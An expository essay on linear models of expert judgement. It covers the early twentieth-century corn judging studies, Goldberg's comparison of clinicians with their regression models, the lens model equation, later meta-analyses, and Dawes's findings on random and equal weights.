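# Linear models of expert judgement and the goals they are meant to serve

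## Experts, fitted rules and the goals behind decisions

A model of an expert is a formula that reproduces one person's judgements. To build one, an analyst collects cases the expert has already judged, records the information the expert had about each, and uses a statistical technique called regression to find the weighted sum of that information that best matches the expert's judgements. Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping or policy capturing. They have applied it to doctors, loan officers, personnel managers and university admissions committees, and the formulas often predict outcomes better than the people they copy. Those people make their decisions for a purpose, such as getting a bank's loans repaid or admitting students who will do good work. A formula fitted to the decisions may or may not capture that purpose, an issue that arose in one of the earliest uses of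 the method, on judges of corn.

### The corn judges

Around 1900, farmers in the American Midwest chose seed corn largely by eye. They took their best ears to corn shows, where judges scored them against a printed card. *Corn and Corn-Growing* (Wallace and Bressman, 1923) describes the ideal ear as ten inches long and seven and a half inches round, with about twenty straight rows of kernels running out over the tip. The men who drew up the cards had sensible reasons, since tightly packed rows meant more grain and less cob, and uniform kernels dropped evenly through a mechanical planter. They assumed that large, well-filled ears would also produce a large crop.

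*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1917 study in which the agronomist H. D. Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn in the spring to forecast the eventual crop, then fitted a model to a typical expert's ratings. The experts agreed substantially with one another, and the model correlated closely with their ratings but only weakly with the actual yield. Judging by the fitted weights, one reason was that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' own ratings were, so this case doesn't show whether the model forecast better or worse than they did. The model probably shared most of their errors, because it followed their ratings so closely.

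Other work from the period supports the conclusion about ear length. The Ohio experiment station selected for long ears in one strain and short ears in another for ten years, and Wallace and Bressman report that the two strains yielded almost exactly the same. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that length, weight, number of rows and kernel size were too weakly related to yield to help a judge. Only ear circumference was significantly related to yield.

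Henry A. Wallace, the farm editor who co-wrote the corn textbook and later became vice-president of the United States, had doubted the shows since 1904. That year he planted thirty-three of the finest ears available, one to a row, and harvested a great deal from some rows and almost nothing from others. In 1923 he concluded from Hughes's study that jobs that consist of thinking could be studied in the same way that the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor had scientifically studied manual jobs such as handling pig iron. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits Wallace with proposing linear models (weighted sums) to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind", 32 years before psychologists took up the idea.

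### From the goal to the formula

The purpose of the judging turned out to be different from what the judge had in mind. Perry Holden, the Iowa professor who promoted the corn shows, had stated that purpose plainly in 1910. In an article that Mosher (1962) reprints in *Contributions of Corn Yield Tests*, Holden wrote that the best ear is the one that will "give the greatest profit per acre year after year". That profit is the goal, meaning what the decision should bring about, whether or not anyone measures it.

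Three steps separate this goal from Hughes's formula. Nobody at a show could observe future profit, so experimenters measured bushels per acre in a test plot. That yield is the recorded outcome, the result used to check a judgement (psychologists call it the criterion). The expert judgement is the judge's score, an attempt to predict the outcome from the look of the ear. The fitted model is a weighted sum of ear measurements that predicts the judge's score. The goal is therefore linked to the recorded outcome, the outcome to the expert judgement, and the judgement to the fitted model, and any of these links can fail even if the others hold.

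The first corn contests for the highest yield let farmers enter a single acre. Wallace and Bressman describe southern entrants who passed 200 bushels with extremely heavy fertilising and a lucky season. The measurements were sound, but practical farmers objected that they had no time for a pet acre. The recorded yield also diverged from the goal of profitable farming, because a record that depended on heavy fertilising and good rain was a poor guide to what would pay on an ordinary farm.

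Show judging did not match yield in Woodford County, Illinois, where growers planted seed from 120 farmers side by side for three years. Mosher, who had judged at many shows, picked out the ten samples closest to the old show type. They yielded 2.4 bushels per acre less than the average of all 120, and the lowest-yielding sample had won a prize at the International Grain and Hay Show in 1920. Ten samples of a plainer "utility" type beat the average by 3.3 bushels, so the look of an ear did carry some information about yield. However, Mosher seems to have sorted the samples after the yields were recorded, which is a reason for caution about the 3.3-bushel figure.

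The historian Alan Marcus notes in *Comment* that Holden's standard for a good ear included its "cheerfulness". A judge could award points for that, but a regression of the judge's scores on inches and row counts would miss whatever part of the score came from it. In Hughes's study, the regression still matched the judges' scores well, but those scores predicted yield poorly.

### Correlations, weights and standardised cues

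A small example makes the terms exact. The figures for these five ears are invented.

| Ear | Length (inches) | Kernel width (mm) | Judge's score | Yield (bushels per acre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7.5 | 65 | 64 |
| B | 7 | 6.0 | 66 | 52 |
| C | 8 | 7.0 | 62 | 60 |
| D | 9 | 8.0 | 78 | 63 |
| E | 10 | 6.5 | 79 | 61 |

Length and kernel width are the cues, the information that both the judge and a model can use. Because length is in inches and kernel width is in millimetres, an analyst standardises them by subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. The average length is 8 inches and the standard deviation is 1.41, so ear E, at 10 inches, has a standardised length of (10 − 8) / 1.41 = 1.41. The judge's scores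 average 70 with a standard deviation of 7.07, which gives ear E a standardised score of 1.27.

The correlation between two columns is the average product of their standardised values. For length and score the five products are 1.00, 0.40, 0, 0.80 and 1.80, and their average is 0.80. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation. This judge tends to give longer ears higher scores, although length and yield correlate at only 0.17 in the table.

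Regression finds the weights that make the squared errors of prediction as small as possible in total. Fitted to the judge's scores, it gives

predicted score = 24 + 4 × length + 2 × width

Each extra inch of length adds 4 points when width stays the same, and each extra millimetre of width adds 2. It would be a mistake to conclude that length counts twice as much as width. Had the analyst measured width in inches, the same judge would have come out with a weight of about 51 on it. With every column standardised the weights are 0.8 for length and 0.2 for width, so a typical difference in length moves the predicted score four times as far as a typical difference in width. (The 0.8 equals the correlation only because the two cues happen to be unrelated in these five ears. Real cues usually overlap, and then the two numbers part.)

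That formula is a model of the expert. Fitting the same cues to the last column instead produces an outcome model:

predicted yield = 21 + 0.5 × length + 5 × width

Its standardised weights are 0.17 and 0.83, nearly the judge's upside down. Researchers who compare people with their environments routinely fit both. In the notation of *Determinants of linear judgment*, a statistical review of such studies, the judgement is

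Yₛ = βₛ₁X₁ + βₛ₂X₂ + … + εₛ

where the X's are the cues, the β's are the weights that the person gives them, and ε is whatever the weighted sum leaves over. A second equation of the same form, with its own weights, describes the outcome.

A third kind of rule, the equal-weights rule, needs no regression. The person building it chooses the direction of each cue (longer is better, wider is better), standardises the cues and adds them. Standardising matters even more here. Dawes points out that adding raw admission-test scores to raw college grades would be nonsensical. Viable applicants ranged over some 300 points on the test and about one point in grades, so the grades would hardly affect the total. Dawes calls a linear model proper when its weights give the best possible prediction of the outcome, and improper when they are chosen any other way. Models of experts and equal-weights rules are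 both improper.

The validity of a judgement or a model's score is its correlation with the recorded outcome. For the five ears, the judge's scores have a validity of 0.30, the model of the judge 0.36, equal weights 0.71 and the outcome model 0.85. The last figure overstates the outcome model's validity because its weights were fitted to these same ears. The model of the judge correlates at 0.82 with the judge's scores, which most people would call a good fit, but it is still a poor guide to yield. Hughes's result followed the same pattern.

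Correlations do not pass intact along a chain. If a model correlates at *a* with the expert, and the expert at *b* with the outcome, then the correlation between the model and the outcome can be as low as

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If the formula's correlation with the expert's judgement and the judgement's correlation with the outcome are both 0.7, the lowest possible correlation between the formula and the outcome is 0.49 − 0.51, or slightly below zero. The formula could therefore be unrelated to the outcome, so finding out how they are related requires comparing them directly. How the outcome relates to the goal is a further question.

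### Why anyone models the expert

Where good records of outcomes exist, Armstrong recommends fitting the rule to them rather than to an expert's forecasts, because knowing what happened should be more informative than knowing what somebody forecast. Often there are no such records. A company that wants to forecast the success of a new product has no past sales to fit. For graduate admissions, Dawes suggests that the real aim is something like "professional self-actualization", which has no precise definition and which nobody could assess until at least twenty years after the doctorate. An expert can still give opinions on such cases, real or made up, and an analyst can fit a regression to those opinions.

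Experts also cost money. Armstrong describes a hospital selection in which twelve physicians each read 200 applicants' folders, at about eight minutes per folder, and then met for two full days. This took about 64 physician-days in all. Once a model exists, a clerk could enter the same data in less than a day.

Experts are also inconsistent. In one study that Armstrong reviews, loan officers saw ten companies a second time and gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of them. The companies had not changed, so the different verdicts on the other 11 per cent were noise, meaning variation in judgement unrelated to the case. A formula returns the same answer whenever it gets the same cues. This consistency is an advantage if the expert's rule is roughly right, but Armstrong warns that if the expert relies on the wrong factors, the model will apply the wrong rule more consistently.

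The first of these reasons is in tension with that warning. Missing outcome data is the best argument for modelling an expert, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the expert's rule is right. Hughes could discover the corn judges' mistake because someone had grown the corn and weighed the crop.

### The model as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal. When people model an expert, the model's score stands in for the expert's opinion, the opinion stands in for an outcome, and the outcome stands in for what people wanted. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work well enough as long as people only observe them. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, gave the best-known warning about using them for control when he wrote on British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse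 once pressure is placed upon ...". Most people know the warning in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Both sentences are called Goodhart's law, but they differ slightly. Goodhart was writing about relationships in data that a government hopes to exploit, such as one between a type of financial asset and the wider economy. Banks can upset such a relationship by inventing new assets. Strathern's wording covers any measure that people aim at, including exam results. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a definition that covers both uses: a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They separate four mechanisms, ranging from selection of measurement error to deliberate gaming. A model of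 an expert is vulnerable to these effects because it consists only of an observed regularity between some cues and one person's past opinions.

Hughes's finding is not an instance of the law, because the relation between ear length and yield was weak to begin with. But the shows did add pressure. Wallace and Bressman explain that a farmer could learn the judges' ideals by attending shows and then pick corn to meet them, which might mean going over 50,000 or 100,000 ears to find a winning sample. To separate hundreds of entries that were nearly equal on the original card, the judges came to rely on what the book calls fancy points, such as a rough dent in the kernel. In the yield tests, smooth corn did slightly better than rough.

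Marcus recounts that Holden adjusted the score card in response to the evidence as it came in, putting more emphasis on the kernels in the middle of the ear and less on those at the ends. Holden also blamed the judges, who he thought had picked inferior corn because they were not following the card closely enough.

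## What a linear model keeps from an expert and what it discards

A regression model of a corn judge always applies the same weights, whereas Holden thought the judges strayed from his card. Whether the model does better than the judge depends on what the fitting removes from the judge's scores and what it leaves in.

### Fitting the model

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes how to fit a linear model to clinicians' judgements. Each clinician rates a set of patients, say a hundred, from cues that the analyst has turned into numbers. A regression of those ratings on the cues gives one weight per cue. The model's rating of a new patient is the sum of the cues, each multiplied by its weight.

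The regression splits each past judgement into the score that the weighted sum predicts and a remainder, called the residual. In the example of the five invented ears of corn, the formula predicts 70 for ear C, but the judge gave it 62, so the residual is −8. The judge scored each of the other four ears 2 points above the formula. If a corn show used the formula instead of the judge, its scores would leave out all five residuals.

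Some of what a linear model discards is noise. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction as reasons why a clinician rates the same case differently on different days, and perhaps the judge had a headache when rating ear C. But a residual can also contain skill. The judge may have known that long ears are good only when the kernels are wide, which no simple sum of length and width can express. Or the judge may have seen mould on the ear when the analyst had recorded only length and width. The analyst can't tell from the scores whether the cause was a headache or mould, and the formula discards the effects of both. It keeps every straight-line response to the cues, including any excessive credit for length.

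### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a standard way of working out how much each of these things matters, based on Egon Brunswik's lens model. The model pictures cues as standing between a person and the thing the person is trying to judge. An explainer by the Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early application, published by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

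A figure like 0.47 leaves the cause of the errors open. Inkblots may carry little information about IQ, or the psychologists may have weighted the factors badly, or they may have weighted them well but erratically. The lens model equation, in the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, separates these possibilities:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- *r* is the expert's validity.
- *Rₑ* is the validity of the outcome model. It measures how well any weighted sum of these cues could predict the outcome (the *e* is for environment).
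- *Rₛ* is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the predictions of the model of the expert (the *s* is for subject).
- *G*, the linear match, is the correlation between the predictions of the model of the expert and those of the outcome model.
- *C* is the correlation between the residuals of the two models. It is above zero when the expert's departures from the weighted sum tend to go the same way as the outcome's.

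The equation is an identity, true of any set of judgements and outcomes. If both are standardised, their correlation is the average of their products. Each judgement is the sum of a predicted part, with standard deviation Rₛ, and a residual, with standard deviation √(1 − Rₛ²). Each outcome splits the same way, with Rₑ in place of Rₛ. Multiplying the two sums gives four products. The two that pair a predicted part with a residual average zero, because regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue and so with every weighted sum of cues. The product of the two predicted parts averages G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and the product of the two residuals averages C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

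Now put the model in the expert's place. The model's scores are exactly a weighted sum of the cues, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the term containing C becomes zero. The validity of the model is therefore

r(model) = G·Rₑ

Subtracting the expert's validity gives the gain from using the model:

gain = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The part before the minus sign is what the model gains by applying the expert's weights without deviation. The part after it is the valid skill the model loses by discarding the residuals. If the residuals are pure noise, C is zero and the model's validity is the expert's divided by Rₛ. Researchers often call Rₛ "consistency", which is slightly misleading because a perfectly consistent expert who followed a curved rule would also have an Rₛ below 1.

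G has the same value in the expert's validity and in the model's. Having the expert rate more cases gives a more precise estimate of the expert's weights but does not improve the weights themselves. For the five ears, G is 0.43, Rₑ is 0.85, Rₛ is 0.82 and C happens to be exactly zero, so the judge's validity is the product of the first three, 0.30. Dropping Rₛ raises it to 0.36, the highest validity that modelling this judge can achieve. The remaining gap to the outcome model is due entirely to G.

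Psychologists in the 1960s disagreed about how serious this problem was. Goldberg quotes Dudycha and Naylor, who concluded in 1966 that people tend to generate "correct" strategies but fail to apply them consistently, so the strategy should replace the person. He also quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who a year earlier gave much the same warning as Armstrong about experts who rely on the wrong things. The equation implies that Dudycha and Naylor are right when G is close to 1, and that Cronbach and Gleser's warning applies when it is not.

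### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the idea on the task of distinguishing psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire. The psychologist Paul Meehl had chosen this problem because clinicians believed that the difference lay in the pattern of the scores, so a weighted sum of the individual scales should do badly. He had collected the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, roughly half of them diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. The study used 11 MMPI scale scores for each patient.

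Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience rated every profile on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scores, then compared the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions with the hospitals' diagnoses. The average validity was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their models. The model had higher validity than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases, and in the other four the clinician's advantage was 0.01 or less.

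With the averages that Goldberg reports, the equation gives

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

This figure is slightly above the true average of 0.28 because the product of averages differs slightly from the average of products. The model's validity is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Applying the weights consistently raised validity by about 0.07, and discarding the residuals lowered it by about 0.05. So the clinicians did have some skill in reading patterns, as they believed, and the models predicted better only because the clinicians' inconsistency reduced validity slightly more than this skill increased it.

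Better weights would have raised validity far more. With a G of 1, validity would have been 0.46, which is 0.15 higher than the average model's. Goldberg also had an even simpler rule, which used knowledge of the diagnoses and consisted of adding three of the scales and subtracting two others. Its validity was 0.44, higher than that of the best clinician (0.39) and the best model of a clinician (0.43).

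A model fitted on all 861 cases might have an unfair advantage, so Goldberg also fitted the models on some of the profiles and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. Fitted on half of the cases, the models still beat the clinicians 86 per cent of the time. Fitted on a tenth, or 86 profiles, they did so 72 per cent of the time. In the 200-patient hospital sample where the clinicians were most accurate, all 29 models beat their clinicians by an average of 0.05 when Goldberg used every case. When he estimated the 11 weights from only 33 cases, the average advantage shrank to 0.01 and the models won 62 per cent of the comparisons. With so few cases, some of the clinician's noise ends up in the weights and affects the model's prediction for every patient.

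The result also varied between hospitals. The average model was ahead of the average clinician in five of the seven samples, but 0.07 behind in one sample of 181 patients.

Goldberg mentions an older experiment that makes a stronger case for modelling. In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson trained people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour by a deliberately non-additive rule. After long practice with feedback, one participant's judgements correlated at 0.84 with the right answers, while a linear model of those judgements correlated at 0.89 with them. This is only one participant in a laboratory, but it shows that a weighted sum of cues can closely approximate a rule that depends on their combinations.

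### Why the model did not improve on the group

Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile and treated the result as the judgement of one composite clinician. The composite's validity was 0.35, higher than that of the typical clinician or the typical model. A regression fitted to the averaged ratings reached only 0.33.

| | Average clinician | All 29 pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear match, G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
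| Predictability of the diagnosis, Rₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fit of the model to the judgements, Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of residuals, C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gained by consistency | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Lost with the residuals | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Validity of the judgement | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging the clinicians' ratings had already removed most of the random error that the regression removes. One clinician's random errors are unrelated to another's, so they largely cancel, and Rₛ rose from 0.77 to 0.89. Averaging keeps the skill that several clinicians share. The residuals of the pooled ratings therefore contained less noise and proportionately more valid pattern-reading, and dropping them did more harm than good.

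Pooling also raised G a little, from 0.68 to 0.72, which modelling one person can never do. The clinicians' weights were wrong in different ways, so some of their errors cancelled out. Pooling would not have removed a misconception that all 29 shared. The drawback is that every clinician has to rate every patient. Goldberg suggests that where clinicians' time is scarce, a model of the pooled judgement is a sensible compromise, at 0.33 against 0.31 for the typical individual model.

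Without outcomes, Goldberg could see no dependable way to find the clinician with the best model, although using that model alone would take less work. Clinicians who agreed closely with the group had models about as good as the group's, while those who disagreed had models that were much better or much worse. Rₛ was unrelated to accuracy, so a model that fitted its clinician closely was no more likely to be right about the patients.

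### When modelling helps, and by how much

Setting the gain above zero and rearranging gives the condition for a model to beat its expert, assuming that the expert has at least some linear match with the outcome:

C < G × Rₑ/√(1 − Rₑ²) × √((1 − Rₛ)/(1 + Rₛ))

For Goldberg's average clinician, the right-hand side is 0.13 and C was 0.08, so the condition is met. It is not met for the pooled judgement, where the right-hand side is 0.09 and C was 0.13. The condition is easiest to meet when the cues predict the outcome well and the expert is erratic.

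Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, connected conditions of this kind to the results of many studies. He concluded that modelling will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and that people can therefore apply it "blindly" where outcome data are missing or vague. His result supports the belief that the model is at least a little better than the expert. It does not show that either is good, because someone who applies the method blindly cannot measure G.

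Later reviews estimated the improvement. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, which covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, gives an average validity of 0.55 for the people and 0.64 for the models of them. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports a much lower average validity for people, 0.39 across 49 tasks.

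Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Many lens model experiments are learning studies, in which people practise a task over repeated blocks of trials, often with feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies with feedback or learning, on the grounds that managers and doctors seldom find out how their judgements turned out. Karelaia and Hogarth included them, but also reported them separately, and their figures for tasks without practice look much like those of the later review:

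| Average | With practice (186 tasks) | Without practice (67 tasks) | Kaufmann and colleagues' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the people, r | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Linear match, G | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Predictability, Rₑ | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fit of the model, Rₛ | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gain from modelling | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

(The averages do not multiply out exactly, partly because some studies left out one of the figures.)

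The important difference is the low G in the two right-hand columns. Only people who practised the task and could learn from it ended up with weights close to the right ones. Modelling is most attractive when an organisation has no record of outcomes, but its experts have then usually never had clear feedback either, so it should expect a G closer to 0.65 than to 0.85.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined the gain across 35 studies and 52 tasks. The average was again 0.07, and the models were ahead on 42 tasks. They report that Armstrong's earlier tally was eight tasks in favour of modelling, one against and two ties. The clearest failures in the 2016 review come from a study in which ten clinicians estimated IQ from Rorschach records. Models of the clinicians did worse than the clinicians themselves by 0.14 to 0.17. The clinicians may have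 seen patterns that a linear model could not express. But each rated only 30 records with ten cues apiece, so the models had three cases for every weight, and poor estimation may explain some of the shortfall.

The reviews do not settle whether linear models improve on experts' judgements. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain at 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. In their working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth report gains of 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. The average C in their data was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts' residuals contained more useful information. Experts were also somewhat more consistent after adjustment for differences between tasks, which leaves less noise for a model to remove.

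A similar contrast appears between people who received their cues as ready-made numbers and people who had to find or read the cues themselves. The average gain was 0.10 with ready-made cues and 0.05 without them, and C was 0.03 and 0.13 respectively. Karelaia and Hogarth attribute this to people who gathered their own information using some that the investigators had not recorded, which a model built from the recorded cues would leave out.

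Comparisons between experts and novices are weak evidence, though, because the two groups mostly did different tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only one study that gave both groups the same tasks. Two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall, and modelling their forecasts made no difference on any of the four tasks. Their temperature forecasts already correlated at 0.96 with the actual temperatures, so a model had little error to remove.

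Kaufmann and Wittmann also argue that all such figures understate the benefit, because measurement error lowers correlations. After they correct for it, the average gain on 44 tasks rises from 0.07 to 0.23, and experts now gain more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). But G already compares two sets of fitted predictions, and Kaufmann and Wittmann themselves describe it as error-free achievement, so adjusting it for the expert's unreliability may count the removal of noise twice. The reversal between experts and novices looks especially doubtful. Multiplying the corrected averages of G and Rₑ that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2013 and subtracting the corrected validity gives a gain of about 0.07 for experts and 0.16 for students, so novices gain more, as they did before the correction. A safer estimate is a gain of less than 0.1, and smaller still for experts.

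### Forecasting the weather in unfamiliar cities

All of these results are correlations, which don't reveal a constant bias. Someone who forecasts every temperature ten degrees too warm can still have a correlation of 1 with the actual temperatures. A regression model of that forecaster reproduces the forecaster's average, so its forecasts would also be ten degrees too warm on average. A recent experiment avoided this problem by measuring error in degrees, and it also compared modelling with giving people better information.

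Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 online participants in the United States to forecast the average high temperature in each month for three cities. One city was in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. The participants were not experts and received no feedback. Some worked unaided. The others first picked one of 18 large American cities and saw a curve fitted to its true temperatures, which they could use as a starting point. Someone forecasting for Sydney, for instance, might pick Miami and shift its curve by six months.

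The researchers then fitted a separate model to each set of 12 forecasts. Each model was a smooth curve through one person's forecasts over the months, rather than a weighted sum of cues like Goldberg's. The curve removed jumps such as an implausibly cold May between a mild April and a mild June. The principle is the same as Goldberg's, since the curve was fitted only to the person's own forecasts and not to actual temperatures.

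Modelling cut the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for unaided participants and by 0.63 degrees for those who had seen an American city's curve. Seeing the curve cut the error by more than four times as much, from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees, before any modelling. A simpler smoothing method, which replaced each forecast with the average of the same person's forecasts for the month before and the month after, worked about as well as modelling.

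The American curve and modelling helped in different places. The American curve reduced the error by 4.8 degrees for American cities but by only 2 degrees for southern ones, where it was a poor guide. Modelling had no clear effect on forecasts for American cities and its largest effect on those for southern cities. Unaided forecasts for southern cities were off by 17.9 degrees on average, and modelling left most of that error in place, because a smooth curve fitted to forecasts that put midsummer in July also puts it in July.

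Knowledge of weather did correct that mistake. Hardy and colleagues gave everyone a ten-question weather quiz and looked separately at the top-scoring tenth of the participants who had seen a curve. For southern cities, those people adjusted the American temperatures in the right direction and greatly reduced the error. Across all participants, adjusting the curve for a southern city made little difference.

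## What a good fit shows about an expert's weights and reasoning

Smoothing was enough to improve the weather forecasts of people with no expertise. Psychologists had long believed that a model of an expert does more than this, keeping the expert's sound principles and dropping the lapses. Dawes gave this explanation in 1971, writing that a decision-maker may follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that a model will recover the principles. He retracted it with the words "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), which quotes the 1971 passage.

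Researchers had only compared each model with the expert it came from. That comparison cannot show whether the expert's weights are useful, because any formula applies its weights consistently, while an expert's judgement can vary with headaches or boredom. Testing the expert's weights requires comparing them with weights that were not derived from the expert.

### Weights drawn at random

Dawes had a research assistant build 10,000 models with random weights for each data set. The assistant scaled every cue so that higher values pointed to higher outcomes. For each weight, he drew a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and removed any minus sign. The models used sensible cues in the right directions but left the sizes of the weights to chance. Dawes wrote that the results greatly surprised him.

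Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes tabulated it again in 1979. The figures are correlations with the recorded outcome, averaged when there were several judges or random models.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model, tested on new cases | Outcome model, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
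| Grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades at Illinois, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Yntema and Torgerson's laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every row. Against random weights they lost clearly in two rows, more or less tied in two and won in one. The win came in the laboratory, where participants had practised with feedback. (The experimenters had calculated each answer as *ij + jk + ik* from the size, shape and greyness of an ellipse. That formula treats the three cues alike, which is why equal weights did as well as the best linear weights.)

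The table contains less evidence about experts than its five rows suggest. Two rows concern the same 90 Illinois students, and the judges in both were graduate students themselves. Only Goldberg's clinicians and the Oregon admissions committee were doing something close to their normal work. The clinicians' weights were about as good as random ones, and the committee's were worse.

### The Oregon admissions committee

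The committee chose graduate students for the University of Oregon's psychology department. In the spring of 1969, the faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. The scale ran from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The cues were each student's Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college.

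The committee's ratings at admission correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. Adding the three standardised cues with equal weights gave 0.48, which was better than a regression fitted to the outcomes of half the students and tested on the other half. Each half had about 55 students, or 18 per cue, and Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights.

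Dividing 0.25 by the outcome model's 0.54 gives the committee a linear match, G, of about 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.72 for the average random model. On these figures, the committee would have done better, on average, with randomly chosen weights.

The committee's figures are uncertain, however. Its rating scale changed from year to year, and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the 0.19. With so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the result for equal weights. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so the comparison cannot show how well it judged the applicants it rejected. The comparison of random with equal weights is more reliable because it does not depend on the committee's ratings.

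### The flat maximum

Suppose that two standardised cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and that 2X + Y is the best predictor of the outcome. Someone who reverses the weights and uses X + 2Y will still produce scores that correlate at 0.80 with the best ones, and so will keep 80 per cent of the attainable validity. Someone who weights the cues equally will keep 95 per cent of it.

Drawing each pair of weights as an arrow on graph paper shows why. When the cues are uncorrelated, the correlation between two weighted sums is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, and a cosine stays close to 1 until the angle is fairly large. The arrows for equal weights and for 2X + Y are 18 degrees apart, and the cosine of 18 degrees is 0.95. Psychologists call this a flat maximum because validity hardly changes as the weights move away from the best ones.

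Random weights benefit from the same geometry. Averaged over thousands of draws, the weights are equal, so the random models scatter around the equal-weights rule. Equal weights must therefore beat the average random model, just as pooling the judgements of Goldberg's clinicians cancelled some of their separate errors. The gap depends on the number of cues. With three uncorrelated cues, the average random model has 87 per cent of the validity of equal weights, and with ten it has 82 per cent. In the laboratory task, which had three cues, the average random model had a validity of 0.84 and equal weights had 0.97, which is also a ratio of 87 per cent. So random weights succeed largely because of arithmetic, and would do so in most tasks of this kind.

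The maximum is not flat everywhere. In the example of the five invented ears of corn, the judge's weights were nearly the reverse of the best weights, and the linear match was low.

The choice of cues and their directions matters much more than the exact weights. If two uncorrelated cues are equally useful, reversing the direction of one reduces the validity of their sum to zero. Adding three irrelevant cues to three useful ones, all uncorrelated and equally weighted, cuts validity by 29 per cent. Dawes and Corrigan attributed success to picking the right variables and knowing how to add, a line Dawes repeated in 1979. If they are right, most of what an expert contributes to a model is a list of cues and their directions, which an analyst could get by asking the expert.

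### Coding the cues and combining them

Experts may also be needed to turn a case into cues. Hillel Einhorn tested this in 1972 with doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. As Dawes describes the study, the doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had lived. The correlations were all close to zero, and some went in the wrong direction. But a regression on the features the doctors had coded predicted survival.

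The doctors had therefore seen something relevant to survival in the biopsies but lost it when they combined their observations into one rating. They were rating severity, not estimating survival time, which may explain part of the failure. Still, a model fitted to their overall ratings would probably have been nearly useless for predicting survival, because it would have reproduced their mistake in combining the observations. Einhorn could make use of those observations only because he had the survival times to fit a model to.

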